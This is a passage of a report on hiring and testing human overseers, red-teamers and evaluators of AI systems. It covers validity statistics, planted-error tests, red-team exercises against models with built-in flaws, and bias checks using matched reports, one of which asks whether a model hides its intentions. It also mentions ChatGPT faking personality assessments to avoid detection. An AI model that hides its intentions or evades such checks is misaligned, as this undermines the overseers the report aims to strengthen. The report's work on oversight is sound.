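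Employers can make faking harder by using forced-choice tests, in which applicants choose which of two equally attractive statements describes them better, such as "I finish what I start" or "I change my mind when the facts change." *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (Dunlop, Xia and Anglim, 2025) reviews this and other methods, including warnings and neutrally worded items, and concludes that many have practical or statistical drawbacks.

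Faking is also difficult to detect afterwards. *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT in each of two experiments. The study exposed the limits of current detection methods, although ChatGPT without coaching did not consistently fake better than people. AI models have improved greatly since then, so employers shouldn't assume this is still true.

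### How well do hiring methods predict performance?

Personnel psychologists have spent decades measuring how well hiring methods predict job performance. The standard summary was a 1998 paper by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues compare the 1998 figures with the lower ones they published in 2022. The last column of the table shows the validity a method should exceed in about 90% of settings.

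| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Situational judgment test | – | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
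| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Openness questionnaire | – | 0.06 | −0.03 |

In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers on a fixed scale. In a work sample test, candidates do part of the job. Methods tied to a particular job were generally better predictors than tests of general traits. Openness, the personality trait closest to open-mindedness, was the weakest predictor in the table.

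The estimates fell mainly because of a dispute about range restriction. An employer can only measure the performance of people it has hired. If it hired people with high test scores, its employees' scores vary less than the applicants' did, and this lowers the correlation between scores and performance. In the simplest case, where the employer hired on the test itself, the correction is:

corrected *r* = *U* × *r* ÷ √(1 + *r*² × (*U*² − 1))

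Here *U* is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. If *r* is 0.25 among employees, the corrected figure is 0.36 when *U* is 1.5 and still 0.25 when *U* is 1.

Researchers had usually taken *U* from studies that tested applicants and followed them after hiring. But about 80% of studies tested current employees, whom the employer had usually chosen in some other way. Sackett and colleagues argue that these employees' scores vary nearly as much as applicants', so the usual correction inflated the results. They made no correction where they had no good basis for estimating *U*.

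Critics reply that employees often vary less than applicants, for example because weak performers leave and strong ones get promoted. *The need for considered estimation versus conservative estimation* objects that the new ranking compares corrected figures for some methods with uncorrected figures for others. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), Sackett and colleagues answer that they support correction when the necessary information exists, and that strong restriction is uncommon in such studies. In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* (2024), Steel and Fariborzi attribute some of the overcorrection for cognitive tests to using national figures instead of recent figures for local applicants.

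Much of the argument is about cognitive ability tests. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts their validity at only 0.22 in data from this century, while Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues argue in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025) that the evidence still supports using them. The dispute matters less for choosing between a work sample and a questionnaire, because the work sample has much higher validity in both the old and new estimates.

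A bigger problem for AI oversight is that these studies measured overall job performance, often through a supervisor's rating. A supervisor may think highly of a quick, agreeable overseer without ever learning which bad outputs that person approved.

### What choosing the top 10% achieves

A correlation is easier to judge as an expected improvement. If test scores follow a bell curve, the top 10% average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. If performance also rises in a straight line with test scores, the expected gain from hiring them instead of choosing at random is:

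gain in performance = *r* × 1.755 standard deviations

The gain is 0.18 standard deviations at *r* = 0.10, 0.53 at *r* = 0.30 and 1.14 at *r* = 0.65. If applicants would catch 60% of an AI system's serious errors on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the people hired would catch about 63%, 68% or 77%, respectively.

The next table applies the formula to figures from this report. Its last column shows where someone who performs as well as the average hire would rank among all applicants.

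| Basis for choosing | *r* | Gain | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOT, for forecasting accuracy | 0.10 | 0.18 | 57th |
| The same, if faking removes about a third of its validity | 0.07 | 0.12 | 55th |
| Work sample, for job performance | 0.33 | 0.58 | 72nd |
| Structured interview, for job performance | 0.42 | 0.74 | 77th |
| Forecasting record, lower estimate | 0.45 | 0.79 | 79th |
| Forecasting record, higher estimate | 0.65 | 1.14 | 87th |

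These figures are for different outcomes, none of them AI oversight, so they show only how much the size of *r* matters. The formula also assumes that *r* is the same for people applying for a real job, that the pool is large and that everyone accepts the offer. Hiring the best of only ten applicants multiplies *r* by about 1.54 instead of 1.755. The gain shrinks further if the best candidates decline.

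### A test for overseers

An overseer's work sample could be a long run of AI outputs in which the employer has planted a few errors. The errors need to be rare, because people check more carefully when they expect many mistakes. The score should count both hits (bad outputs stopped) and false alarms (good outputs blocked), or candidates could do well by blocking everything.

Suppose two candidates each check 400 outputs, of which 20 are bad. Priya stops 16 of the bad ones but also blocks 38 good ones. Luis stops 12 bad ones and blocks 4 good ones. Luis is better at telling good outputs from bad, according to the headline study's discernment formula (2.6 against 2.1). But Priya's mistakes do less harm in total if missing a bad output is more than 8.5 times as harmful as blocking a good one, because she misses four fewer bad outputs and blocks 34 more good ones.

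That comparison depends on how common errors are. If only one output in 1,000 is bad in real use, Priya is preferable only when a miss is at least about 450 times as harmful as a false alarm. This would favour Luis for a system that drafts routine letters, but might not for one that controls a power station. The employer has to decide how harmful each mistake is before seeing the candidates' scores, or it may choose the weighting that suits its favourite.

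Rare errors also make the test noisy. With 20 planted errors, the score of someone who would catch 70% in the long run has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If candidates' true rates also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability of the score is only about 0.49. With 80 errors it rises to 0.79, but keeping errors at 5% of outputs would require 1,600 outputs. At 30 seconds each, the test would take over 13 hours instead of a little over three.

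The longer test might not be worth the time. If a perfectly reliable version correlated at 0.50 with job performance, the shorter test would correlate at about 0.35 and the longer one at about 0.44. By the formula above, hiring the top 10% would bring a gain of 0.61 standard deviations with the shorter test and 0.78 with the longer one. An employer could instead hire with the shorter test and keep planting errors in the overseers' daily work, to get hundreds of scored decisions per person within months.

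### A test for red-teamers

An employer could choose red-teamers by having candidates attack an AI system they have never seen, with, say, twelve flaws of different kinds built in. One flaw might appear only in very long conversations and another only in a particular language. The main score would be the number of different flaws a candidate finds in a day, so nine versions of one trick would count as one flaw.

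A second person should be able to reproduce each flaw from the candidate's report, because developers can't fix a problem they can't reproduce. Candidates should lose points for false reports. Since the employer can only plant flaws it has thought of, candidates should also get credit for real flaws that nobody planted. Finding these may be the best sign of talent, though there will be too few to rank every candidate this way.

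Luck matters here too, because a candidate may happen to try the right language first. Testing everyone on two or three systems would show whether the same people keep doing well. Building these systems takes skilled work, and the employer will need new ones once candidates start describing the flaws online.

Candidates could also have an AI model do much of the searching. Banning such tools would make the test less like the job, while allowing any tool would favor candidates who can afford the best ones. A reasonable compromise is to give everyone the same tools under supervision. The employer could also run the tools alone, to see whether each candidate finds anything they miss.

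### A test for evaluators

Candidates for evaluator roles could rate the quality of research reports that come in matched pairs, with the same method but opposite conclusions. For example, one report might conclude that a model hides its intentions and the other that it doesn't. The employer would ask for candidates' opinions beforehand, give the two reports in each pair different surface details, and show them several days apart. Half of the pairs would use a sound method and half a flawed one.

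Suppose a candidate gives these average ratings out of 7:

| Method | Conclusion the candidate agrees with | Conclusion the candidate disagrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6 | 5 |
| Flawed | 4 | 2 |

Her myside bias score is the difference between the column averages, 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. Her score for telling sound work from flawed work is the difference between the row averages, 5.5 − 3 = 2.5. The employer needs both scores, because someone who gives every report a 4 shows no bias but is useless as an evaluator.

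This test also needs many pairs of reports. If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of one point, and candidates' true biases have a standard deviation of half a point, four pairs give a reliability of 0.33 and twelve give 0.60. The reports should cover subjects the evaluator will actually judge, since people who are biased about one issue are often fair about another.

A gap between the two columns may partly reflect reasonable doubt, as in the example of the doctor and the drug trial. Employers can reduce this problem by including reports on invented systems and paying each candidate a bonus if a randomly chosen system passes.

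*The Ideological Turing Test* offers another behavioural measure of open-mindedness. In such a test, people argue for a position they reject, and judges try to tell their arguments from those of real supporters. An evaluator would find it hard to pass without understanding the other side. But a good lawyer can argue a case without giving it fair weight, so the test could supplement matched reports but not replace them.

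### When nobody knows the answer

Some of the most important judgments can't yet be checked, such as whether a model would be safe to run unsupervised for five years. Scoring candidates against the majority opinion of current evaluators would select people who share that majority's mistakes.

Employers can instead ask for probabilities on related questions that will soon have answers. For example, candidates could predict whether an independent team will reproduce a test result, or what score the next version of a model will get on a benchmark. Employers could measure accuracy with the Brier score, as in the forecasting tournament. Good short-range forecasters may not be good at the long-range questions, but their short-range forecasts can at least be checked. Employers can also still use matched reports to test whether someone applies the same standard to both conclusions, because nobody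 has to know which conclusion is true.

Work samples have other drawbacks. Sackett and colleagues note that they don't suit jobs that people learn after being hired, and that tests made for one job take time and money to develop. In American studies, Black people's average scores were 0.67 standard deviations below white people's on work samples, compared with 0.23 below on structured interviews. Relying on a work sample alone could therefore make a team less diverse. Combining it with a structured interview may reduce that effect and improve prediction.

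### Is a questionnaire still worth using?

A questionnaire costs almost nothing, and AOT predicts performance on many bias tasks even among people of similar ability. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the employer can afford to give work samples to only 100. If faking reduced the correlation between AOT scores and performance to 0.07, choosing the 100 highest scorers would still give a small gain in expected performance, about 0.12 standard deviations over choosing at random.

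A questionnaire adds less for candidates who also do a work sample. If the work sample has a validity of 0.33, the questionnaire has a validity of 0.10 and the two don't overlap, their best combination has a validity of about 0.34. The gain from choosing the top 10% would then rise from 0.58 to 0.61 standard deviations. Faking or overlap would make this increase smaller.

The main danger is giving the questionnaire too much weight. *The Ideological Turing Test* cites an analysis in which Janssen and colleagues concluded that no set of items from the 41-item AOT scale could validly rank individuals on open-minded thinking. That conclusion may be too pessimistic, since scores correlate with performance, but it is a good reason not to reject someone for scoring a few points lower. Using the questionnaire to screen applicants also favors people who fake their answers over candid people, who may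 be the ones an employer wants to write its safety reports.

Situational judgment tests, which ask what a person would do in a described situation, are also cheap to give to many people. Sackett and colleagues put the validity of these tests at 0.26. Erceg, Vrhovnik and colleagues have developed one for AOT, but such tests still rely on what people say they would do.

Structured interviews can also make self-descriptions more informative. Interviewers can ask every candidate to describe a conclusion they abandoned, explain what changed their mind and name someone who could confirm it. Candidates can still exaggerate, but they have to supply details that someone can check.

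### Procedures that make individual bias matter less

Putting people in teams or training them in probability may improve judgment more than selecting different people. In the forecasting tournament, random assignment to a team correlated 0.30 with accuracy. If about half of the forecasters were in teams, teams improved accuracy by about 0.6 standard deviations, over three times the gain from choosing the top 10% on AOT. Training in probability, also randomly assigned, correlated 0.17 with accuracy, or about 0.35 standard deviations.

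Blinding hides information that could bias a judgment. An evaluator can assess a study's method before learning its conclusion, or grade a model's answers without knowing which company made it. When Jettinghoff's participants decided what counted as evidence before knowing which side it supported, they no longer detectably favoured weak evidence for their own side. Overseers could likewise record their own answer before seeing the AI's. Blinding isn't always possible, since an evaluator may recognise a model's style or need to know how the model was built.

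A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each misses 30% of bad outputs and their misses are independent, both will miss 9%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss about 20%. Two people with the same training who both read the AI's explanation first may therefore add much less protection than the organisation expects. If either reviewer can block an output, false alarms will also rise.

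The AI Act already applies this idea to systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Under Article 14, a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under the law. Separate confirmation matters because a second person who knows the first one's verdict may simply agree with it.

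Reviewers on mixed teams may be less likely to make the same mistakes. Annotators in the *STAR* study judged hate speech somewhat differently depending on whether they belonged to the group under discussion. An organisation could also borrow from the COVID-19 debate experiment by having one evaluator make the best case that a system is safe and another make the best case that it isn't.

Feedback has some of the best experimental support. Shaw and Nave's participants handled a chatbot's advice much better when they received both payment and feedback. Planted errors would let overseers learn within a day what they had missed, instead of waiting for a real failure.

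Those scores could also show whether the hiring test had worked, but only with enough people. With 30 overseers, an observed correlation of 0.30 between test scores and later performance would be compatible with a true value from about −0.07 to 0.60. Most organisations employ too few overseers to learn much alone, so they would need to use the same test and share results.

Independence has less direct evidence behind it, but it still makes sense not to tie evaluators' pay and promotion to whether a product passes. Evaluators also need a way to report a bad result to someone who doesn't profit from the release. The same applies to overseers, and the Act requires that they have authority and support as well as competence. A skilled overseer who expects blame for every delay may notice a bad output and approve it anyway.
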